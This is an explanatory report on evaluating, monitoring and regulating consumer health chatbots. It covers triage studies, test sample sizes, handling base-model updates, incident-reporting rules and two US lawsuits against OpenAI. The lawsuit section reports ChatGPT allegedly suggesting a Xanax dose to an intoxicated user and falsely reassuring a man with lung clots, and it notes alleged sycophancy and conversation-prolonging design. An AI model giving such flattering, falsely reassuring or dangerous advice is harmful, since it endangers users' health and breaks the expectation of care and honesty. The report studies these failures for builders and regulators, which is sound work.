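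For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests that a company could compare its tool with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". That comparison suits a tool that replaces a clinician's advice, but many users of a consumer chatbot would otherwise search the web, ask a relative or do nothing. A company could reasonably test its tool against those alternatives too. It should report both results, because a tool might do better than a web search and still be much worse than a pharmacist.

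### The test of ChatGPT Health's triage

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's health mode judged the urgency of a case. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, calls this the first independent safety evaluation of the product in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases in 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, producing 960 answers. Three physicians had independently assigned each case to one of four urgency levels, from non-urgent to emergency, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

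ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning it rated them as less urgent than they were. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. It under-triaged others, including diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) and the early stages of respiratory failure.

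In one of the respiratory cases, the chatbot described the danger correctly in its explanation but then advised the patient to wait, according to DHInsights. A test that only checked whether the answer mentioned the danger would have passed this response.

The abstract by Ramaswamy and colleagues also gives failure rates of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. The 48% is hard to reconcile with the 52% under-triage rate for emergencies. Emergency is the highest level, so every wrong answer to an emergency must be an under-triage, and the two rates should match. They add up to 100%, which suggests that 48% is the share the chatbot got right. If the 35% is also a share of correct answers, the chatbot recommended more care than needed in most non-urgent cases.

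The chatbot was also more likely to recommend less urgent care when symptoms were played down in the case description. The odds ratio was 11.7, which would raise the rate of this mistake from 10% of cases to about 57%, for example, rather than make it 11.7 times as likely. This is one of the more useful findings for a builder because people often play down their own symptoms. The researchers found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender.

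One of the journal's reviewers, in the published *Peer Review File*, called the design and analysis rigorous but thought the chatbot's tendency to choose middle levels probably reflected its training data. The 52% also depends on which emergencies the clinicians chose. A set with more strokes and fewer cases of ketoacidosis would have given a lower figure. The result is therefore strong evidence that the tool had serious blind spots, but weaker evidence of how often it missed real emergencies.

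OpenAI has since replaced the models. The newer ones scored above 99% on emergencies in the company's own tests, but that doesn't show how they would do on Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases.

### How people performed with a chatbot's help

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised study of how well members of the public assess medical scenarios with a chatbot's help. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios from a set of ten. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

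| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either task.

Some of the difference came from what people typed. A model tested alone received the whole scenario, while participants often left out details a doctor would have asked about. The models sometimes mentioned the right condition alongside several wrong ones, and the user had to choose. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

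Errors at each step compound. Suppose users supply the important facts 80% of the time, the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, and users understand and accept a correct answer 70% of the time. The whole process succeeds in only about 53% of cases, and a perfect model would raise that only to 56%. A builder could gain more by making the tool ask for missing facts and give one clear instruction at the end.

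The models also did poorly at choosing the level of care on their own, getting it right 56.3% of the time, so users weren't the only problem. The models' near-perfect score for naming conditions hid this weakness in the advice that matters most for safety.

All three models are now several generations old. Newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, so the exact percentages probably don't describe current tools. The participants were also acting out scenarios. Someone with real chest pain knows more about it than a written scenario can convey and has a stronger reason to pay attention, but may also be frightened or confused. The most durable finding is that neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly people would do. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with human users before release.

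### Microsoft's study of difficult diagnoses

Microsoft's researchers reported much better results in *Science* on 22 October 2026 for a system called MAI-DxO. It starts with little information about a patient, whereas most medical AI receives all of it at once. It then selects what to ask, what to look for in a physical examination and which tests to order, and updates its assessment as results arrive. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that runs a simulated panel of clinical experts to make these choices.

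Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

There were 304 hard cases, and the doctors got 36% right when they could use textbooks and search the internet. Without those aids, they got 22% right, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The news report also repeats TechCrunch's criticism that the doctors were generalists, whereas in a real hospital specialists or a team would handle cases this difficult. That criticism is weaker for the emergency cases, where the system was still far ahead.

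The study shows that AI can diagnose a well-documented case better than general physicians. This doesn't conflict with the poor results that Bean and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different things. Microsoft's system got accurate answers to its questions and results for the tests it ordered. Someone using a consumer chatbot may misunderstand its questions, misread a home monitor or stop replying, and the chatbot can't order a blood test.

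The step-by-step method could still help a consumer tool because it directly addresses the problem of missing information, but we won't know whether it helps enough until someone tests it with untrained users. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital. The study will provide better evidence of clinical value, although clinicians will be present, unlike when someone uses a chatbot at home.

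The underlying models matter less here than in the other studies because the orchestrator can work with different ones. In 2025, Microsoft's researchers ran it with OpenAI's o3, which has since been replaced, and found similar gains with models from several other developers.

Another study from 2026 used records from a real emergency department. OpenAI's o1, an even older model, gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked from information that hospital staff had already collected, so this result is also weak evidence of how well a patient could describe the problem alone.

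### A newer test of urgent respiratory cases

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems. The researchers collected 150 answers from each model, including 50 about high-risk situations.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all answers | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
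| Over-triage, all answers | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk answers | 4 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Recognised every warning sign, high-risk answers | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

ChatGPT-5.5's under-triage rate in high-risk cases was 8%, far lower than the 52% for ChatGPT Health, but the comparison is rough because the cases covered different illnesses and the scoring rules differed. The weakest of the three base models under-triaged almost three times as many high-risk cases as the best, so a builder can't assume that a result for one company's model applies to another's.

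Even with the best result, four failures in 50 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 17%.

### How many cases a test needs

The FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes, which Lenz expects to be one of the main difficulties.

Suppose that a tool misses a share *p* of all emergencies. The chance that it handles *n* independent cases without missing any is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it has passed all *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

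(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the tool passes all 300 cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, the tool would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

| Emergency cases passed with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Most missed emergencies per million consistent with the bound |
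|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 100 |

The true number could be much lower than the figure in the last column, or even zero. A test with 300 cases can't distinguish a tool that misses no emergencies from one that misses several thousand in a million.

The largest platforms could realistically have a million emergency conversations. If one in 1,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week had an emergency, the total would pass a million in less than a month. At the same rate, a small add-on with 10,000 conversations a year might have ten emergency conversations, and a 1% failure rate would mean about one miss every ten years. A test result that is adequate for a small product can therefore be inadequate for a large one.

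If the tool misses one of 300 test cases, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The company would need about 475 cases in total, with no other misses, to bring it back to 1%.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Thirty emergencies, each written in ten different ways, make 300 prompts, but the tool may pass or fail all ten versions of an emergency together, depending on whether it recognises the illness. If that happens for every emergency, there are effectively only 30 cases, and the bound is about 10%. The 960 answers in the ChatGPT Health study likewise came from only 60 cases.

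The bound also applies only to emergencies like those in the test. Clinicians tend to describe the important symptoms clearly when they write test cases, whereas real users misspell words, mention chest pain as an afterthought or say that it's probably nothing. Suppose the 300 clearly written cases represent 90% of real emergencies, and the tool misses 20% of the other, untested kind. In a million emergencies, it would miss 20,000 of the 100,000 untested ones, twice the maximum of 10,000 that the test seemed to imply for the whole million.

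Real past cases reduce this problem but are slow to collect. If one conversation in 1,000 is an emergency, a shadow deployment would need about 300,000 conversations to find 300 emergencies. Most companies will have to use cases written for testing for rare emergencies and real messages for everything else.

A company must test non-urgent cases as well as emergencies, because a tool that sends everyone to hospital would pass every emergency case. Hall Render notes that the FDA is considering both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, partly because such referrals can make people less likely to trust the next warning.

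### A test plan for the three versions

No rule sets the size of these tests. The plan below is one reasonable starting point for a small company.

| | What counts as a serious failure | Minimum testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: explains a medicine | A wrong fact from the leaflet, a judgment about the user's dose, or a missed danger sign | Pharmacists check a sample of answers for each medicine. Testers try to draw the add-on into giving dose advice. It faces 300 independent emergency cases. |
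| Version B: interprets the user's readings | All of those except permitted comments on readings, plus false reassurance | The same tests, a shadow deployment, and a study in which people with home monitors use the add-on and say what they would do next. |
| Version C: tells the user to change the dose | Any unsafe dose, or advice to someone who should see a clinician first | All of the above, then a prospective study in which a clinician approves every change before the patient makes it. |

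Version A needs emergency cases too, because someone reading about side effects may be experiencing them. The study of human users is the most important addition for Version B. Participants should type in their own words, and some should have low reading ability or little experience with chatbots. The company should compare the participants with people who have only the leaflet.

Having a clinician approve Version C's recommendations protects patients during the study but hides some of the risk of releasing the tool without that approval. The company should record the add-on's recommendations before clinicians change them. If clinicians overrule one dose in 20, Version C isn't ready to advise patients alone, even if nobody in the study was harmed.

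The company should run every test on the complete add-on, with the same base model, instructions and leaflets that the public will use. It should also decide beforehand which results would stop the release. If Version B fails one of its 300 emergency cases and the company rewrites the instructions, it can reuse the old cases to check the fix. But it needs new cases to estimate the failure rate, because it has rewritten the instructions to pass the old ones.

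## Monitoring the tool, handling model updates and reporting harm

Testing before release covers only the version tested. If the base-model developer replaces the model three months later, Version B of the blood-pressure add-on may start telling people with high readings not to worry, even though its builder hasn't changed the instructions. The builder therefore has to keep testing after release and decide in advance what to do if the answers get worse. If a wrong answer seriously harms someone, the builder may also have to tell a regulator within days.

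### Why a tool can get worse after release

The most obvious cause of a change in a tool's performance is a new base model. OpenAI automatically moves a custom GPT to a new model when it retires the old one. The new model may be better on average but worse at the builder's task, because the builder wrote and tested the tool's instructions on the old one. Hall Render lists other parts that can change, including the guardrails, the way the tool retrieves documents and the user interface. On a chatbot platform, a company other than the builder controls most of these.

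A tool can also go out of date even if its software doesn't change. A new guideline might lower the blood-pressure target, or a pharmacy chain might start recommending the add-on to older patients who take many other medicines. Version B would give the same answers as before, but they would be less suitable.

US device rules deal poorly with gradual change. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality management regulation, a design change triggers new verification after release. A generative AI device can drift without a distinct design change, so the rule might never require its maker to test it again.

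### What to do when the base model changes

The builder needs a procedure before launch, because it may get little warning of an update:

1. The supplier tells the builder which version is coming and when, as their contract should require.
2. The builder runs a fixed set of test questions on the old and new versions on the same day, with the same instructions and leaflets.
3. It compares the results with a stopping threshold that it wrote down beforehand.
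4. If the new version fails, the builder stays on the old version, or returns to it, while it looks for the cause.

If the supplier might change the model without notice, the builder can run some of the test questions every night. Innolitics asked the FDA in October 2024 whether nightly tests would be enough to catch such a change. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raises the same problem and, according to Covington, asks what contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to these updates.

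Returning to the earlier model after an update is easiest for a separate app that calls a fixed version of the model, but only until the supplier retires that version. A chatbot platform may not keep the old model available. In that case, the builder of Version B would have to switch it off or cut it back to Version A, which only explains medicines. The builder should also test Version A on the new model, since the update could have affected it too.

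### A worked example for Version B

The company keeps 400 ordinary questions about readings and medicines, plus 300 emergency cases, to test the tool. Before the update, it decides that it will stop the update if the score on the ordinary questions drops by an amount that would have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, or if the new model misses any emergency that the old one caught.

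| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions passed | 380 of 400 | 368 of 400 |
| Emergency cases passed | 300 of 300 | 297 of 300 |

The score on ordinary questions has fallen from 95% to 92%. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some results would have changed even without an update. To judge whether the fall is real, the company looks only at the questions whose result changed. Suppose 18 went from pass to fail and 6 from fail to pass, giving the net loss of 12.

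If the two models were equally good, each of these 24 questions would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 18 changes for the worse is:

P = [C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.011

C(24,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 questions out of 24. A fall this large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the company should treat it as real. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and it assumes the questions are independent.

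If 14 changes had been for the worse and 10 for the better, the probability would have been 27%, and the update would have passed. The score would still have fallen by one percentage point, which, if real, would mean about 100 more poor answers in an add-on with 10,000 conversations a year. The test can easily miss a change of this size, so a pass doesn't prove that the new model is as good as the old one.

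The company should stop after the three missed emergencies, even though they could be due to chance. If three results change and each is equally likely to get better or worse, the probability that all three get worse is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, which is well above the 5% threshold. But someone could have a stroke while the company waits for stronger evidence. After stopping, it can run each missed case another 20 times on both models. If the old model passes all 20 runs of a case and the new one fails 6, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1%.

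A pharmacist or doctor should also read all 18 newly failed ordinary answers, because the statistical test counts every failure equally. Some may have failed for a minor reason, such as leaving out the date of a leaflet, while others may contain false reassurance.

Nightly testing needs a stricter threshold. At 5%, the company could expect up to 18 false alarms a year, and its staff would probably start ignoring them. At 0.1%, it would get about one every three years, but it would take longer to notice a modest decline.

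### When a change needs a new review

A company may need a regulator's approval to update an authorised tool, even if the update passes the company's own test. In the United States, the maker of a device cleared through the 510(k) route generally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or that substantially alters its intended use.

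A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for certain changes in advance. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the maker submits the plan with its application and the FDA reviews them together. The plan lists the intended updates and specifies how the maker will test and introduce them. If the FDA authorises the plan and the maker follows it exactly, the maker can make those updates without another submission. An update that isn't in the plan, or that fails the plan's tests, is subject to the ordinary rules. The founder of Innolitics has compared the arrangement to a software method in which programmers write the tests first, except that here the tests are approved in advance.

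Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, software that monitors intensive-care patients' heart traces, blood pressure and oxygen levels and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. If the maker planned to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, it would have to tell users on the label that the device has such a plan and that its performance may change.

That maker chooses the new data and knows what it wants to improve, but a builder waiting for another company's next base model doesn't know what data it will use or what it is meant to improve. Hall Render warns that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify fully in advance. The builder could specify the 700-question test that a new model must pass, but the FDA would have to accept a plan that describes the test in detail and the change hardly at all. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering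 options ranging from having the maker record the change in its quality system to requiring FDA authorisation first.

A builder can reduce the problem through design. Innolitics describes UpDoc's cleared diabetes software as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. If Version C worked this way, a new base model might explain a dose badly, but it couldn't change how the software calculates the dose.

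In the EU, the manufacturer of a certified device must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes, and the notified body decides whether to reassess the device. The European Commission's proposed revision would let the two agree on a change control plan, and the manufacturer could then make the changes listed in the plan without first telling the notified body, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*.

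| Change to an authorised add-on | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in an answer | Record it in the quality system | Record it in the quality system |
| Moving to a new base model | New clearance if safety or effectiveness could change significantly, unless an authorised plan covers it | Notify the notified body first if the change is substantial |
| Adding dose advice to Version B | New clearance, because the intended use changes | New assessment, probably in a higher risk class |

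Version B might have no US authorisation, with the company relying instead on the FDA's enforcement discretion. There would then be no clearance that needed updating, and the company could replace the base model without asking the FDA. In the EU, the same replacement could require a notified body's review.

### The FDA's ideas for monitoring after release

The FDA's discussion paper suggests several ways to monitor a generative AI device. One is repeated benchmarking, in which the maker regularly repeats the kinds of tests the device passed before release and compares the results. This takes few resources and can detect changes in the model, but not changes in the questions users ask.

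Independent clinicians could also review a sample of real conversations. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but a random sample will contain few emergencies. If one conversation in 1,000 is an emergency, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none. The company should add conversations to the sample that mention danger signs such as chest pain or blurred vision. The builder of a custom GPT can't do any of this because they can't read the conversations.

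Drift monitoring means tracking measurements that might reveal a change in performance. For example, if Version B recommends urgent care in 4% of conversations one week and 2% the next, someone should find out why. The cause could be harmless, such as a news story that brought in many healthy users.

The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring. Hall Render reports that the agency recognises it would have to evaluate those systems too. A monitor that runs on the same base model as the add-on might miss the same emergencies.

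### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before release

The discussion paper also asks whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after release. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one version of a model on one group of people, months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for most devices because the supplier may replace the model before the study ends.

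The American Hospital Association has shown some interest in a similar approach, suggesting that detailed monitoring plans could make clearance simpler, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept the exchange in practice. The agency's earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks already said that it might authorise a device while questions about effectiveness remained, if data would be collected after release. In her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to do this. She gives no count of decisions, but a company would still be unwise to build its launch plan around such a concession. Lenz also thinks that the FDA may need new legal powers for its monitoring ideas.

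The exchange is also harder to justify for consumer chatbots because the company often doesn't learn what happened to the user. If Version B wrongly reassures someone who has a stroke two days later, the company may have only a record of a polite conversation that ended with thanks. It would have to contact users afterwards to find out whether they needed care, and many wouldn't reply. More uncertainty might be acceptable for Version A, whose mistakes are usually mild, but it is hard to defend for Version C.

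### Who has to report harm, and how quickly

The main US reporting rule is in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* It covers information a device maker receives "from any source", which could include an app store complaint, and the maker must report even without proof that its device caused the harm. The maker must also investigate each event and include in its report what it can learn by contacting the person who reported the event or testing the device. A separate eCFR rule requires five-day reports for the most urgent cases.

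Article 87 of the MDR (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) sets the EU deadlines for device makers to report incidents. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, and can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

The AI Act has its own reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). Like the Act's other high-risk duties, it will apply to medical devices from August 2028, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. To avoid duplicate reports, device makers will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Discrimination by a chatbot might be one example.

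| Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline after becoming aware | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device maker | Its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | 30 calendar days | FDA |
| US device maker, urgent cases | The company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or the FDA has asked in writing for such reports | 5 working days | FDA |
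| EU device maker | A serious incident with at least a reasonably possible link to the device | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system in the EU | Death, serious harm to health or certain other serious harms; for medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement | National authority |
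| Maker of a health chatbot that is neither a device nor high-risk | No specific duty to report harm from its answers | None | Nobody |

Suppose Version B tells a user that a blood pressure reading of 190 over 125 isn't dangerous, and the user has a stroke. The company finds out on Monday, 1 March 2027. If Version B is a certified device in the EU, the company must report the stroke by 11 March. If the FDA regulates it as a device in the United States, the deadline is 31 March, or 8 March if the company realises the same day that it must act urgently to protect other users. If the FDA is exercising enforcement discretion, it won't expect a report.

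The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. Makers of higher-risk devices would also have to prepare fewer periodic safety reports. Arthur Cox's *MDR/IVDR Overview of the Commission's December 2025 Proposed Amendments* says makers of class IIb and III devices would update them once in the first year after certification and then every two years, instead of every year.

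A company that fixes its tool may also have to report the fix. Under eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, a US device maker that corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting to do so. Going back to an old base model could count as a correction. An EU manufacturer must normally report such a correction before making it, unless the case is urgent.

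The company should save the instructions, the model's version number and the relevant conversations before it changes anything. Taylor Wessing notes that under the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect the later investigation. A small builder can't preserve a base model that runs on another company's computers, so it needs the supplier's help.

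### Where a user of an unregulated chatbot can report harm

In the United States, someone harmed by a chatbot that isn't a medical device can complain to several organisations, but none of them has to investigate every case:

| Where to report | What happens to the report |
|---|---|
| The builder or the platform | No device law requires the company to investigate it or pass it to a regulator. |
| MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary reporting scheme | The FDA can use it to look into a product, including whether the product should be regulated as a device. |
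| The FTC or a state attorney general | Officials can use it as evidence of misleading claims, but the FTC does not resolve individual complaints. |
| A state licensing board | The board may act if the chatbot falsely claimed to have a licence. |
| The AI Incident Database, an independent public collection | Editors decide whether to publish it. No company or regulator has to respond. |

Patients can send voluntary MedWatch reports at any time, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting*. However, MedWatch is designed for medical products, and a report about a general chatbot may not lead anywhere if the FDA decides that the chatbot isn't a device. The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI but relies heavily on published accounts, so it is less likely to include an injury that never reaches a newspaper or a court. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy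 countries, runs an incident monitor that also draws on news reports.

In the EU, if the tool is a medical device, the national authority must record a patient's report and make sure the manufacturer learns of any suspected serious incident without delay. If the manufacturer decides the incident wasn't serious, it must explain why, and the authority can still require a full report. In the United Kingdom, patients can report problems with medical software through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

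If the tool isn't a device, EU users lose most of this protection. The EU's general product safety rules require manufacturers to report accidents that cause death or serious injury, but it is debatable whether those rules cover software sold by itself. Developers of the most powerful base models must separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. That duty could cover a death linked to a chatbot's advice, but the developer may never hear about an injury involving someone else's add-on.

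Researchers at the University of Oxford suggested requiring AI health tools to collect feedback inside the tool, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. This would make it easier for companies to learn about harm. A clear "this advice harmed me" button would help users who realise what went wrong to report it, but it would not capture harm to users who die or who never connect their stroke with the chatbot's answer.

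Even where no law requires it, the company behind the blood-pressure add-on could name a clinician to read every complaint, follow the EU's 10-day deadline for its own investigations and send serious cases to MedWatch. If the add-on runs on a chatbot platform, the company would also need to list its own contact address in the add-on's description, because complaints sent to the platform may never reach the company.

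## What an injured user must prove in a US court

Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice can sue even if no regulator acts. Most of these suits rely on legal claims that courts developed long ago for dangerous goods and careless conduct, and judges have only begun to decide how well those claims apply to chatbots. Two suits against OpenAI concern medical advice directly. Each began with a complaint, a document containing allegations that the people suing have not yet had to prove.

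### Turner-Scott v. OpenAI

Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 12 May 2026 over the death of their son Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), they allege that Nelson began asking ChatGPT in January 2024 how to combine drugs safely, and that it was still refusing to answer in April. They say its answers became more and more specific after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, and that its memory feature recorded that he had a "severe" substance use disorder.

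On 31 May 2025 Nelson had been drinking and had taken a large dose of kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects. According to Dupré, in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*, he felt sick and asked ChatGPT whether Xanax, a sedative, could help. ChatGPT mentioned a risk but also suggested a dose, calling it one of his "best moves right now". He developed blurred vision and hiccups, which can be a sign of shallow breathing, but ChatGPT never told him to get medical help. He died from the combination of alcohol, kratom and Xanax.

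The family's lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT did not give even a basic warning that the mixture could be fatal. This is hard to reconcile with their own complaint. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT had said earlier in the same conversation that mixing sedatives for a certain kind of high is "how people stop breathing".

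OpenAI replied that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care. It said its current safeguards guide users to real-world help.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor discussed earlier, sued on 22 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* says he had several dizzy spells in June 2025, one so severe that he had to stop mid-sermon. An emergency crew examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT then told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. It said his condition would become serious only after another 8 to 10 episodes.

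Hours before his emergency on 13 July, Winters asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it called this "not something dangerous". Doctors found large blood clots in both lungs and concluded that the clots had developed because he had moved so little. Winters says he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI replied by pointing to its terms of service and its newer models, and by saying that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue. That last remark suggests the company will dispute what caused the injury.

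As of early December 2026, neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on whether its claims are valid.

### Defective design

This claim uses strict liability, which means the user does not have to prove that the company was careless. In California, the user must show that:

- the company supplied a product with a defective design
- the user used it in a way the company could foresee
- the design was a substantial factor in the injury.

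A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The second test favours the user because, once the user shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Both complaints blame the same five features of GPT-4o: its memory, its human-like manner, its tendency to agree with users, its habit of prolonging conversations, and a limit on how much of a conversation it could take into account. Winters's lawyers argue that a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT already refused some requests, such as those for copyrighted song lyrics.

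The plaintiffs have applied the consumer test badly. They write that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which has nothing to do with blood clots and reads as if it were written for a different suit. They can probably amend the complaint.

Strict liability covers only products, which is a harder problem for an injured user. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article published by the University of Minnesota's law school.

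The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the mother's claims proceed, including defective design and failure to warn. Commentators disagree about whether the ruling classified the chatbot as a product. One article was headlined *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open.

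Conway's opinion falls between these readings. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Her ruling does not bind the California court hearing Turner-Scott and Winters.

Her distinction matters a lot for medical advice, because the harmful part of the product is often a sentence. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court applied California law to claims by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It accepted that aeronautical charts are products, because pilots use them like instruments, and suggested that software might be too.

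ChatGPT's remark about Winters's groin looks like an error in the mushroom book, while a memory feature that records a user's severe drug problem and then helps personalise drug advice looks more like a faulty instrument. The design claim is therefore stronger when plaintiffs can trace the injury to a feature that affected many conversations than when they object to a single wrong answer.

### Failure to warn

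A company must warn users about dangers it knew of, or could have discovered from the scientific knowledge of the time, unless ordinary users would recognise them without a warning. The user must also show that a better warning would have prevented the injury.

Winters's lawyers argue that a short label stating that ChatGPT could make mistakes was inadequate. They cite OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, in which the company acknowledged that the effects of health uses needed more research, as evidence that it knew of the danger. They also cite OpenAI's figure of 230 million people asking health questions each week. The company published that figure in January 2026, after both injuries, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in mid-2025.

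Winters may have trouble proving that he would have heeded a warning. People in his church were already urging him to go to hospital, but he stayed at home. His lawyers argue that he had come to trust ChatGPT more than the people around him, so a warning from ChatGPT might have persuaded him. That argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on whether a jury believes him.

In Nelson's case, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's remark about people who stop breathing was a warning. His parents could reply that ChatGPT cancelled that warning by recommending Xanax later in the same conversation. They have the better argument, since a user can hardly follow both.

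### Negligence

To win an ordinary negligence claim, the user must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. The claim does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument fits a medical case like Winters's poorly, because he was the person at risk and he described his own symptoms to ChatGPT for weeks.

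Both complaints cite a rushed launch as evidence of carelessness. Nelson's parents allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's release to the day before a Google announcement and cut months of planned safety testing to about a week. But Nelson died a year after the launch, and Winters had his embolism about six weeks later. OpenAI had updated the model several times by then, including a major change to its memory in April 2025. The plaintiffs will need to show that proper testing in 2024 would have revealed the failures of 2025, or that OpenAI should have caught them later.

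The standard of care is also in dispute. The Next Web reports that Winters's lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. A careful physician who heard about dizziness, weeks in a recliner and a tender groin would consider a blood clot, while the standard for a software company might only require it to make sure its chatbot sent such a person to a doctor. On the facts in the complaint, ChatGPT failed to meet the lower standard too, so Winters may not need the higher one.

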